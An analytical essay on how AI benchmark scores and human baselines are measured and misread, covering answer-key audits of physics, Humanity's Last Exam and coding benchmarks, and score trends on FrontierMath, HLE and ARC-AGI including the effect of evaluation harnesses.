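Many of these disputes would be easier to settle if readers knew how the human score came about. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, which they developed in consultation with 23 experts. When a developer compares a model with people, the standard asks the developer to:

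- describe the people and how it recruited them;
- give statistics on their performance, and explain how their test differed from the model's;
- describe how it elicited their performance, which would naturally include time, tools, pay and instructions.

A developer without a human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or impractical, and offer another point of comparison.

McCaslin and colleagues, citing a 2025 review by Wei and colleagues, write that developers often describe a model as "above human average" without making clear how expert the humans were. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the whole STREAM checklist. All three reports included several of the recommended details, but many details were reported inconsistently and a few were missing from all three.

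Explaining the differences between the two tests has become more important. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how outside testers struggled to evaluate Claude Fable 5 because it refused some questions or passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. If the testers count refusals as wrong answers, the score partly measures Anthropic's safety policy, and comparing it with an expert's score would be misleading.

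STREAM covers how well a study is reported, not how good its test is. *LongReasonArena* gives its participants' background, their exact instructions and their average time per question, but its baseline could be off by 15 points or more. Declerck and colleagues go further and ask researchers to train people properly, pay them well and publish every individual answer. Publishing the answers costs almost nothing and would let readers calculate the average, the best score and, where several people answered each question, the majority vote.

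### When a rough baseline is good enough

Good human studies are expensive, and a rough baseline is often better than none. A rough baseline is good enough when the gap between people and models is large compared with the plausible error. When o1-preview scored 41.7% on SimpleBench, a baseline of nine people was enough to show that people were ahead. Even if the true human average had been 74%, the bottom of the wider interval, people would have led by 32 points. Once models scored within a few points of the baseline, it could no longer show who was ahead.

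The alternative to a small study is often the test maker's intuition, which can be far worse. The forecast in the 2023 study with 87 volunteers was off by about 20 points. *BrainBench* (2026) has 100 questions designed to be trivially easy for people, but its creators acknowledge that they have no formal human baseline. All eight models failed three of the questions on every attempt. The paper interprets these failures as shared blind spots in reasoning, which they may be, but faulty questions would produce the same result.

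If five people independently gave the official answer to each of the three questions that every model fails, a fault in the questions would be an unlikely explanation. This would require several people to answer each question, instead of one as in SimpleBench. Spreading 225 answers over the whole test gives a better estimate of the average human score, but concentrating them on the questions that every model fails is a better way to find out whether those failures are real.

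## Audits of questions that models are marked wrong on

Experts can also check whether a failure is due to the model or the test by reading the question, the official answer and the model's answer. Several teams have done this for well-known benchmarks since 2025, and they attribute a large share of the failures to flaws in the test.

### What a bad answer key does to scores

An answer-key error is an item whose official answer is wrong, or which has no single right answer. If a share *e* of the items have such errors, a model's score is

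score = (1 − *e*) × *a* + *e* × *h*,

where *a* is its accuracy on the sound items and *h* is how often it happens to give the official answer on the faulty ones. The table shows a test of 500 questions with 10% bad keys.

| | Model X | Model Y | X's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on sound questions | 99% | 95% | 4 points |
| Test score if neither matches a bad key | 89.1% | 85.5% | 3.6 points |
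| Test score if Y matches four in ten bad keys | 89.1% | 89.5% | −0.4 points |

In the second row, a perfect model would score 90%, so X has only 0.9 points left to gain rather than the apparent 11. The lead is only slightly smaller, but by the unpaired formula it falls from 3.7 standard errors to 1.7, because scores near 90% are noisier than scores near 100%. A paired comparison avoids most of this drop, because both models miss the same 50 faulty questions.

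The third row is worse because the wrong model comes first. Y could match incorrect answer keys by guessing on multiple-choice questions, by making the same mistake as the question's author, or by training on data that included the keys.

Errors in an answer key create a false gap between human and model scores when the human figure doesn't come from the same test and key, but from an estimate or the question writers' own answers, for example. If people know 97% of the answers, a chart would then show them at 97% and X at 89%. If those people took the same test under the same key, they would score about 87%, and X would still be about two points ahead.

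A grader that rejects correct answers to good questions does similar harm, and the amount depends on how each model phrases its answers. *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?* (Ye, Niu and colleagues, 2026) examines tests that ask short questions about images and compare the answers with a reference text. One model identified an airline as "Air France" and got no credit because the reference answer was "Airfrance". The researchers had a language model re-read about 37,000 rejected answers, after checking its judgement against people's on a sample of 570. On ST-VQA, which asks about text in photographs, it accepted between 28% and 48% of the rejected answers, depending on which model had written them. On a set of chart questions with mostly numerical answers, it accepted at most 4%.

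These corrections hardly changed the ranking of the four open models in the study. But on ST-VQA, the average correction was 9.2 points and the two closest models were 1.4 points apart. A small lead on such a test may therefore have little to do with understanding images.

### The physics re-grading

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, September 2026) reports an audit of six physics benchmarks. The reviewers were physicists, mostly faculty and graduate researchers at Yale. PHYBench, PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics take their questions from existing exercises and exams. Experts wrote the questions for the other three: CMT-Benchmark (condensed matter theory), CritPt (research-style problems) and the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam.

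On four of the six benchmarks, the team reviewed only the questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed. The model had up to five attempts at each question on PHYBench and Humanity's Last Exam, and one attempt on the other two. Physics PhD students then decided whether each failure was caused by a flaw in the question or its official answer, by the grader, or by the model.

| Question set | Failures reviewed | Faulty question or official answer | Grader error | Model error |
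|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, physics | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |

The model was at fault in only 4 of the 152 failures from the public-source sets. Many of the other 148 came from clear errors in the test. PHYBench's grader compares formulas by the number of edits needed to turn one into the other, and it gave no credit for a rope tension of *P*/(3√6) because the reference answer was √6*P*/18, which is the same quantity. A PRISM-Physics question offers three choices for an electron's flight time but gives neither a distance nor a speed. GPT-5.6 Sol replied that the time could not be determined, and the grader marked it wrong.

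One question from Humanity's Last Exam asks for the ratio (1 − cos *θ*₁₄)/(1 − cos *θ*₃₄). The official answer was −√2, which can't be right because neither the numerator nor the denominator can be negative. The question's author made a mistake in the last line of arithmetic, and the correct value is 2 − √2.

The team then excluded or repaired the faulty questions and scored three models again, using a language model as the grader. The scores below are averages over four attempts, except the original CritPt scores, which Artificial Analysis averaged over five.

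| Benchmark | Questions | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100 → 87 | 26.5 → 90.2 | 39.5 → 87.6 | 46.5 → 89.9 |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 → 74 | 13.0 → 94.6 | 7.5 → 84.8 | 11.3 → 87.8 |
| UGPhysics | 100 → 82 | 83.0 → 92.1 | 78.3 → 87.8 | 86.5 → 90.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, physics | 202 → 116 | 47.3 → 78.7 | 47.0 → 75.7 | 41.0 → 64.9 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 → 49 | 61.0 → 87.2 | 53.5 → 85.2 | 50.5 → 78.1 |
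| CritPt | 70 → 54 | 32.3 → 87.5 | 28.6 → 78.2 | 17.7 → 54.6 |

PHYBench originally put Gemini 20 points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. After correction, all three models are within 2.6 points of each other, so the original ranking mostly reflected whose formulas the grader could recognise. On CritPt, correction widened the gap between first and third from 15 points to 33. Faults in a test can therefore create or hide gaps between models. On the last three benchmarks, some of the gap to Gemini may exist because the other two models could use tools and Gemini could not.

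### The 86 questions that left the exam

Removing questions, rather than re-marking answers, accounts for almost all of the rise in GPT-5.6 Sol's score on Humanity's Last Exam from 47% to 79%. The original score is equivalent to about 95.5 right answers out of 202. Dividing 95.5 by the 116 questions that remain gives 82%, slightly more than the corrected score. Removing any 86 questions that the model had failed would have raised its score about as much, so the 79% is valid only if these particular questions were right to exclude.

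The reviewers could see the model's answer and an AI-written preliminary review when they made that decision, and they knew that the model had failed every question they saw. Two people reviewed 84 of the 98 failures and disagreed on 24, which a third review settled. In 13 of those 24, one reviewer blamed the question or its official answer and the other blamed the model. Even if all 13 had stayed in the exam as genuine failures, the correction would still have been large, with GPT-5.6 Sol scoring about 71%.

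The audit also covered only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol was marked wrong on, so a faulty question that Sol got "right" and Claude Fable 5 got "wrong" was never reviewed and still counts against Fable. Sol's lead over Fable grew from 0.3 points to 3.0, but the unpaired standard error of that lead on 116 questions is about 5.5 points, so this evidence is too weak to choose between the two models.

### Chemistry, biology and the rest of the exam

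Ansari and colleagues cite MMLU-Redux, a re-annotation of MMLU by Gema and colleagues, as a precedent for checking a benchmark after its release. On Humanity's Last Exam, the chemistry and biology questions were checked before the physics questions. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that in 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse compared the official answers in those two subjects with the published literature, using human reviewers and AI analysis. FutureHouse judged about 29% of the answers wrong or misleading, and released a smaller, vetted set of questions. The exam's original reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to verify the answer in full.

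That is about twice the 15% that the organisers estimate for the whole exam. The two figures needn't conflict, because the subjects differ and "misleading" is a looser standard than "wrong". The physics audit implies an even higher rate of at least 43%, since it found 86 faulty questions among the 202 and nobody checked the 104 that GPT-5.6 Sol had passed. High rates are less surprising for this exam because its filter made questions with wrong answer keys more likely to be included.

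Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, tried to check all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question, official answer and worked solution, several models attempted each question eight times, and the team's own experts then decided. They accepted 668 questions unchanged. For the faulty questions that seemed repairable, two groups of experts independently proposed corrections, models suggested others, and a final reviewer chose a version, which produced 1,143 revised questions. They labelled the remaining 689 "uncertain", often because the subject was outside the team's expertise.

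Fewer than 1,143 of the 2,500 questions (46%) had bad answers, because in some of those 1,143 only the worked solution was faulty, which doesn't affect scores. The results on the text-only questions allow a better estimate. Each model's gain on the whole exam is about a quarter of its gain on the questions whose wording or answer changed, which implies that those questions make up roughly 26% of the total. Some of the changes only fixed notation, so the share of wrong answers should be lower than that.

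| Model | Whole exam | Questions with a changed wording or answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 → 48.2 | 19.0 → 48.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 → 46.8 | 20.0 → 50.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 → 43.3 | 14.4 → 52.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 → 38.8 | 14.2 → 48.2 |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0 → 38.2 | 14.2 → 48.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 → 36.4 | 7.9 → 47.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9 → 29.0 | 8.3 → 43.1 |

The order on the whole exam stays the same, except that a tie for fourth place is broken, and the spread of scores barely changes. On the changed questions alone, GPT-5.2 rises from third to first, but its 2.3-point lead is less than one standard error. The faulty questions had little effect on the ranking of these models, but they distorted the absolute scores and therefore any comparison with people.

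The weaker models' results are odd. Grok scored about 24% on the questions whose wording and answer were unchanged, and 43% on the repaired ones. Three things could explain the gap. Some questions may have passed the exam's filter only because their answer keys were wrong, and would be fairly easy with the right answer. The unchanged questions also include the uncertain ones, whose answers may still be wrong. Finally, models helped propose the repairs, so some new answers may be the ones that models tend to give. Zhai and colleagues treated the models' output as secondary evidence, but their results can't rule this out.

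Some of the repairs are also open to argument. One question is about speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text and a large model accepts or rejects each word. The task is to give the share of drafted words that would be accepted if the same model did both jobs. The official answer was slightly under 100%, because drafting and checking run different calculations on the hardware and round numbers differently. The revised answer is exactly 100%, which is right in theory, but an engineer could reasonably defend the original.

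### Tests that reject working code

In programming benchmarks, the answer key is a set of automatic tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined 138 of that benchmark's 500 bug-fixing tasks, chosen because the company's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in about 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

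In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required details that the task never mentioned. One task is to make a diagram tool read type hints, but its tests try to import a function called `get_annotation`, so a working fix fails if its function has any other name. In another 18.8%, the tests check for features beyond those in the task description. One task describes a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests came from a change that fixed three.

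If those 82 tasks were impossible and the rest were sound, the highest reachable score would be about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier, so the test had little room left. But 84% isn't a hard limit, because GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one of them, its reasoning included the software version in which a required but unstated parameter first appeared. It had evidently learned details of the project in training, so tasks like this separate models by what they have seen before.

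Tasks that pass expert review can still be flawed. SWE-bench Verified came from a 2024 audit in which three engineers checked each of 1,699 tasks and OpenAI kept 500 that seemed fair. About one in six of those 500 has since failed a closer inspection.

### Right answers to bad questions

An audit that checks only the answers marked wrong can't lower a model's score. The score stays the same if the model was wrong, and rises if the grader was wrong or if a bad question is removed. The model also keeps every point it earned on a bad question, whether by luck or by making the same mistake as the question's author. This is a fair objection to the audits of SWE-bench Verified and of four of the six physics sets.

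Ye, Chandran Suja and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on 380 multiple-choice questions from *BioEVAL*, a bioengineering benchmark. They then shuffled together the 20 questions that the fewest models had answered correctly and the 20 that every model had answered correctly, and sent them to 17 experts without saying which were which. The experts wanted changes to 16 of the 20 hardest questions and 5 of the 20 easiest, a difference that chance would produce about once in 800 tries.

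The experts objected to 80% of the 20 hardest questions and 25% of the 20 easy ones, which no model got wrong. They couldn't tell which questions the models had failed, so the difference shows that failure does point to faulty questions. Their usual complaints about the hard ones were ambiguous wording, unclear phrases such as "least important", and more than one defensible answer. Some of those objections would have come up for almost any question, and an audit of the hard questions alone would have had no background rate to compare with the 80%. With only 20 easy questions, that background rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 47%.

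The background rate allows a rough test of the physics result. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 104 questions from Humanity's Last Exam that no one reviewed. If a quarter of them were faulty and the team dropped those too, its corrected score would fall from 79% to about 73%. If better answer keys instead turned all the passes on those faulty questions into failures, it would fall to about 56%. That case is very pessimistic, because most of BioEVAL's flagged questions needed rewording, and a badly worded question can still have the right key. Even so, the score would remain above the original 47%, so the objection makes the size of the correction uncertain but doesn't eliminate it.

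Undeserved passes may be more common in programming. In its later audit of SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI also looked for tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. This was the main fault in 4.1% of the 731 tasks according to its AI-assisted review, and in 9.4% according to the human engineers. Correcting those tasks would lower some models' scores.

The audits of the remaining two physics benchmarks address the objection more directly, because experts reviewed every question, whatever the model had answered. On CMT-Benchmark, they found faults in 30 of the 50 questions, repaired 29 and dropped one. With the same grader, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 26 points higher on the corrected set. The reviewers were told to outline their own approach before looking at the official solution, but they could use AI tools, and only one person checked each problem.

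For CritPt, the experts reviewed 56 of the 70 problems, repaired 19 and dropped two. They had no access to the official answers, so they worked out their own. Before any repairs, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.6% on the 56 problems when graded against the experts' answers. Even if it had failed all 14 others, it would have scored 66% overall, about twice the published 32%.

The wording of the questions can't explain this, because it hadn't yet changed. Either the published grading rejected many correct answers, or the two teams ran the model differently, for example with different access to tools. Tools can't fully explain the difference, since Gemini 3.1 Pro had none and its score tripled. Anthropic separately reached a similar result. It had experts correct 31 of the problem statements, and Claude Fable 5.1 then scored 88.4%.

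### Failures that survive an audit

After all the corrections, GPT-5.6 Sol still failed at least three of its four attempts on 45 of the physics questions, 19 of them from Humanity's Last Exam. Some of these questions may still be faulty, but the model made real mistakes on others. In one, it correctly found three numbers (48, 16 and 128) but added their reciprocals, when the question asked for the sum of the numbers. In another, about a projectile that explodes in flight, it reasoned about the centre of mass of the fragments where they land, even though they can land at different times.

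These mistakes show that the model is fallible, but they don't show that it does worse than physicists. No group of physicists has taken the corrected tests under exam conditions, so there is no human score to compare with the 79%. The audit removes most of the reason for believing in a large gap, but it doesn't establish how small the gap is or whether the model or physicists would score higher.

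Audits sometimes find that most of the answers marked wrong really were wrong. *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models* examined 253 wrong answers on the exams that Spanish doctors, nurses, psychologists and pharmacists take to enter specialist training. It attributed only 12 (4.7%) to a faulty question or key, and most of the rest to gaps in knowledge or errors of reasoning. Another language model assigned these labels and no clinician checked them, so the exact figure isn't very reliable. Still, it is far below the 97% in the public physics sets, so a fault rate from one benchmark clearly can't be applied to another.

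The most convincing support for a real gap comes from people who succeed where the models fail, under the same grading. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Clinical Audiology (AUDIOLOGYBENCH)* compared two audiologists with four models using 16 deliberately hard cases. All four models made a critical error on 11 of the cases. The audiologists answered the same 11 without notes or other aids, before anyone had graded the models, and made no critical errors in 22 answers. If the questions had been unfair or the grading faulty, the audiologists would have been marked wrong too. The models made critical errors in 81% of their answers on the 16 cases, compared with 35% across the whole benchmark, so the choice of hard cases affects the size of the gap but does not account for its existence.

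## Large gaps followed over time

An audit can establish that a model's failures are real, but not how long they will last. Researchers measure that by giving the same test to each new generation of models. The results show when the best models start to get questions right, when their scores reach the ceiling, and how long the test separates them in between.

Epoch AI's capability curves give a rough idea of how long a benchmark can separate the best models. The number of capability points a model must gain to raise its score from 10% to 90% is 4.39 divided by the curve's slope. That is about 21 points for ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) and 55 for WeirdML (slope 0.08). If the best models gained 15 points a year, ARC-AGI would separate them for about 17 months and WeirdML for more than three and a half years. On a steep curve, a gap can look permanent for years and then close quickly.

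A rising score is hard to interpret because developers may have made the model more capable, given it new tools, changed the software around it, or trained it on tasks in the same format.

### FrontierMath Tier 4

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of mathematics problems. The best score at its launch in July 2025 was about 5%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Claude Opus 4.5 was still below 10% in early 2026, as The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports. GPT-5.5 then reached about 75% and Claude Fable 5 reached 88%. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 97.6%.

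The later scores come from a revised version of the tier, but the corrections can't explain much of the rise. If a fifth of the original problems had been unsolvable, dropping them would have raised a score of 5% only to 6.25%.

The published percentages fit a test of 41 problems, of which GPT-6 Astra would have solved 40 and Fable 5 36. A test this short easily separates Opus 4.5 from Fable 5, but it is less reliable for separating models released a few months apart. Fable's 13-point lead over GPT-5.5 is about five problems, so it could be luck, as could o3's five-question lead on MATH-500. Astra's four-problem lead over Fable is even weaker evidence of a real difference.

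OpenAI reports that Astra helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by at most 186, improving on the best earlier bound of 240. This is better evidence that mathematical ability rose over the period, because familiarity with a test's format would not produce a new theorem.

### Humanity's Last Exam, with and without tools

Scores on Humanity's Last Exam have risen more steadily. When the exam was first published, every model tested scored below 10%, according to Scale AI, which helped create it. o3-mini, released soon afterwards, reached 13.4%, and Scale AI listed a top score of 25.3% in August 2025. By June 2026, Claude Mythos 5 had reached 59.0% without tools. Scores probably climbed more slowly partly because the exam covers more than a hundred subjects, so no single new skill would let a model answer most of its questions.

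R&D World (2026) collected the developers' own figures for four models.

| Model | No tools | With tools | Gain from tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4 | 52.2 | 10.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8 | 57.9 | 8.1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8 | 64.7 | 7.9 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0 | 64.5 | 5.5 |

Tools helped the weaker models more, which cut the spread from 17.6 points to 12.5. They also eliminated Mythos 5's small lead over Mythos Preview. Comparing GPT-5.5's score without tools to Mythos 5's score with them would give a gap of 23 points, almost a quarter of which would come from the tools.

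The tools given to Mythos Preview were web search, code execution and a way of summarising long sessions, according to a published summary of Anthropic's model card. Anthropic blocked known sources that discuss the exam, and marked an answer wrong if a transcript check confirmed that the model had retrieved it from one. The exam's organisers had also removed questions whose answers were easy to find online. Simply looking up answers therefore probably explains only part of the gain.

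In OpenAI's September table, the scores with tools are 65.0% for Claude Fable 5.1, 63.8% for Fable 5, 63.6% for Opus 5 and 57.2% for GPT-6 Astra. Astra trails Fable 5.1 by 7.8 points, which is more than five standard errors on 2,500 questions, so the choice of questions is unlikely to explain the gap. Different tools might explain it, since two companies can mean different things by "with tools". The three Claude models are within about one standard error of each other.

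Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard* avoids part of this problem because one organisation tests every model, on the 2,158 questions without images. In August 2026 it listed Fable 5 at 55.5% and Opus 5 at 54.9%, a difference of less than half a standard error, so the exam could not separate them. It still has room for better models, because both scores are far below the maximum of about 85% implied by the exam organisers' own error estimate. Corrected answer keys would raise both scores.

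### Three versions of ARC-AGI

The researcher François Chollet devised ARC-AGI to test whether a system can solve kinds of puzzles it has never seen. The ARC Prize Foundation now runs it. The kind of human testing differed for each version. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the testing for the first two, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes it for the third.

| Version | The task | Human testing | What earns 100% |
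|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2019) | Work out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid | Two people scored 97% and 98% | Every answer grid exactly right |
| 2 (2025) | The same format with harder rules | Between 2 and 10 people tried each puzzle, and at least two solved each one in the final test | Every answer grid exactly right |
| 3 (2026) | Play turn-based games without instructions | About 500 people played the games | Every level finished in no more actions than the human baseline |

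In version 3, the model receives a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and a list of legal actions. Zeng, Wang and colleagues point out in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that it gets no rules, stated goal or list of objects. It has to experiment, work out what counts as winning, and plan accordingly.

The first two versions of ARC-AGI no longer separate the leading models. ARC Prize's *Results* lists ten models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at exactly 98.5% on version 1. On version 2, OpenAI's o3 scored 3% in May 2025, according to Chollet and colleagues' *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). Claude Opus 4.5 was the best commercial model in December 2025 at 37.6%, and Claude Fable 5 reached 89.2% the following June. By November 2026, the newest flagship models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic scored between 93.8% and 95.8%. Both versions still separate weaker models from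 the leaders. Reflection's Beam 1.0, for example, scored 74.0% on version 1 and 23.5% on version 2.

### What 100% means for people

ARC Prize reports that people can solve 100% of versions 2 and 3, but a typical person doesn't score 100%. Suppose each of ten people has an independent 30% chance of solving a version 2 puzzle. There is an 85% chance that at least two of them solve it, so most puzzles this hard could stay in the test, even though each person would average 30% on them. The selection rule resembles the one for GPQA Diamond, since both keep puzzles that people had solved. GPT-6.2's 95.8% is below the reported human figure but may well be higher than most individuals would score.

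The human scores on version 1 come from only two individuals, who attempted a different set of puzzles from the one used to rank models. A model's half-point lead over the better of them therefore means little.

The rule for version 3 depends on how many actions a player takes. For each level, ARC Prize set the baseline at the median number of actions among the people who finished it. Suppose six people play a level. Five finish it in 20, 30, 40, 60 and 80 actions, and one gives up, so the baseline is 40. For illustration, let the score be the baseline divided by the player's number of actions, with a maximum of 100%. The six people then score 100%, 100%, 100%, 67%, 50% and 0%, an average of 69%. In this example, a chart that puts people at 100% would overstate a model's distance from the average player by 31 points.

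The rule can therefore widen the human gap, but it can't account for most of the gap in ARC-AGI-3 at launch. According to Zeng and colleagues, the best verified score in March 2026 was 0.51%, against a human reference of 100%. ARC Prize found that once a frontier model understands a game, it usually needs about as many actions as people do. So although a rule based on actions could in principle give scores that low to models that finish every level with far more actions than people need, the early models probably didn't understand the games at all.

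Near the maximum score, the rule hides differences between models. With a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, GPT-6 Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Another model that only matched the baseline on every level would also score 100%. Publishing the action counts would keep the test useful for longer, because they can keep falling after the score reaches its maximum.

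### One model, two scores

The best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to 100% in less than eight months, but only in a setup that ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize's standard setup carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long sessions.

| Model | Date (2026) | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
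|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8 | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3 | 100 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 79 | 97.7 |

The standard scores for the two November models come from Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). ARC Prize lists Fable's 97.7% without naming the setup, but the GPT-6 score in the same list is from the adapted setup, so Fable's probably is too.

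Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by about 9 points in the standard setup but trails it by 2 in the adapted one. A change of setup also reversed a ranking in July. Opus 5 was far ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol on the official scores, but The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI put Sol ahead by running it with OpenAI's own software and two extra settings.

The reasoning setting also affected results in the standard setup, where GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%. It scored twice as high with reasoning turned off (35.2%) as with the "low" setting, which suggests that these scores are noisy or depend heavily on what the model happens to write in its notes. In the adapted setup, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% across all six settings.

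### Which score should count

ARC Prize defends the standard setup because it gives every model the same minimal interface, with all the information needed to solve each game. Deciding what to remember is part of the task, and ARC Prize expects a future artificial general intelligence to manage it. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* takes a similar view of the 99.9% score, since the same model scores 62.7% with the benchmark's own software.

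OpenAI replies that no benchmark measures a model alone. In July the official software discarded Sol's reasoning after every action, which is not how the model normally works. OpenAI says its two changed settings better match real use and weren't aimed at ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder reports that the two sides also disagreed over whether ARC Prize had used an older type of interface that put OpenAI's model at a disadvantage.

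OpenAI has the better argument when models are compared with people. The human players remembered their reasoning between moves, so a model that loses its reasoning after each move has a handicap they didn't, although it can write notes and they couldn't. The adapted setup is also closer to what a customer would use. It was cheaper too, at $17,332 for GPT-6 Astra's run at maximum effort, compared with $26,098 in the standard setup.

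The standard setup is more useful for ranking the models of late 2026 because it leaves room above the best score, while the top models' adapted scores are all within a few points of the ceiling. It also keeps differences between companies' software from counting as differences between models, although it may favour a model that writes good notes. ARC Prize now publishes both results with clear labels, which seems right to me because a single ranking would hide that the leader depends on the setup.

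### Separating ability from tools, setup and practice

Comparing the two setups lets us attribute part of the rise to the model and part to the setup. The standard score rose by 54.9 points from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra with the setup unchanged. Changing Astra's setup then added 37.2 points. This split depends on which change is counted first. OpenAI's July result suggests that the adapted setup would already have lifted Sol from 7.8% to above 30%, which would leave less of the rise to credit to the new model.

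Tools and purpose-built software can close much of the gap with no change to the model. In July, Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened, and use it to plan. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 95.35%, compared with 13.33% in ARC Prize's own test. The higher score is somewhat inflated because the researchers reran games that scored below 80 at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better score. They could also refine their software on the games, since these were public. But the reruns are unlikely to explain a difference of 82 points.

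ARC Prize saw something similar when it let GPT-6 Astra run code. The model wrote a maze solver for one game, then added programs for combat and for predicting patrol movements. Participants in the human study had no such tools, so a score obtained this way measures the model and its tools together.

Practice on the format is the hardest explanation to test. ARC Prize keeps the games behind its official scores semi-private, which limits memorisation, but a developer could train on the public games or on imitations of them. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that people and programs had played more than a million games by May 2026. The foundation's 2026 competition suggests how much preparation for one format can raise scores. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tufa Labs won the version 3 contest with 72.56%, using a system that can run offline and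 so can't call GPT-6 or Claude. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same in the standard setup, although the contest and the leaderboard use different games.

A new version of a test can show how narrow earlier progress was. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% on version 2 of ARC-AGI but 7.8% on version 3. Models with similar scores on version 2 can also differ widely on version 3. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on version 2 and 2.55% on version 3, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9% and 72.44%. The drops show that closing the gap to human scores on static puzzles hadn't closed it on unfamiliar problems in general. They don't prove that the version 2 scores came from practice, because version 3 also requires exploration and memory, and Inkling and Sonnet may not have used the same setup.

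ARC Prize said at launch that a full score on version 3 would not prove general intelligence, and it repeated this when Astra got a full score. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real work.

### Thresholds, and what cost adds

Gaps can close even more abruptly on pass-fail tests. GPT-5.6 Sol had no successes on the UK AI Security Institute's hardest cyber range, and then GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run.

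A jump like this can come from a fairly small improvement. Suppose an attack takes 30 steps and fails if any step fails. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete the attack about 4% of the time. At 99.5% per step, it will succeed 86% of the time. Real agents can often retry a failed step, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show why going from no successes to all successes doesn't measure how much more skilled the newer model is.

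The range does establish a threshold between Sol and the two Astra models, which is useful to anyone deciding which safeguards a model needs. But the success rate can't rank models on the same side of it, so it couldn't separate Sol from an older model that also never succeeded. Models with perfect records can also differ in reliability, since a model with a true success rate of 80% would succeed in all of ten runs about 11% of the time. Counting the steps each model completed would help rank the models below the threshold.

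Above the threshold, cost can separate models that always succeed. If one model can break into a network for the price of a meal and another for the price of a car, far more people can afford to misuse the first. Cost also helps interpret lower scores. In December 2025, ARC Prize reported that the best competition entry on version 2 of ARC-AGI scored 24% at $0.20 per puzzle, while Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% at $2.20. A user with thousands of easy puzzles might reasonably have preferred the cheaper system. A year later, the winning entry scored 91.25%.

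Cost does not measure ability, however, because it changes when a developer changes its prices. Mowshowitz notes that Fable 5.2 is considerably cheaper to use than Fable 5.1, so a run would cost less even if the new model took the same steps. Cost comparisons with people are even less reliable, because whether a model is cheaper than a person can depend on how the person's cost is counted. ARC Prize paid its players about $12.78 per game before bonuses, but puts the electricity equivalent of the brain's energy at less than a tenth of a cent.
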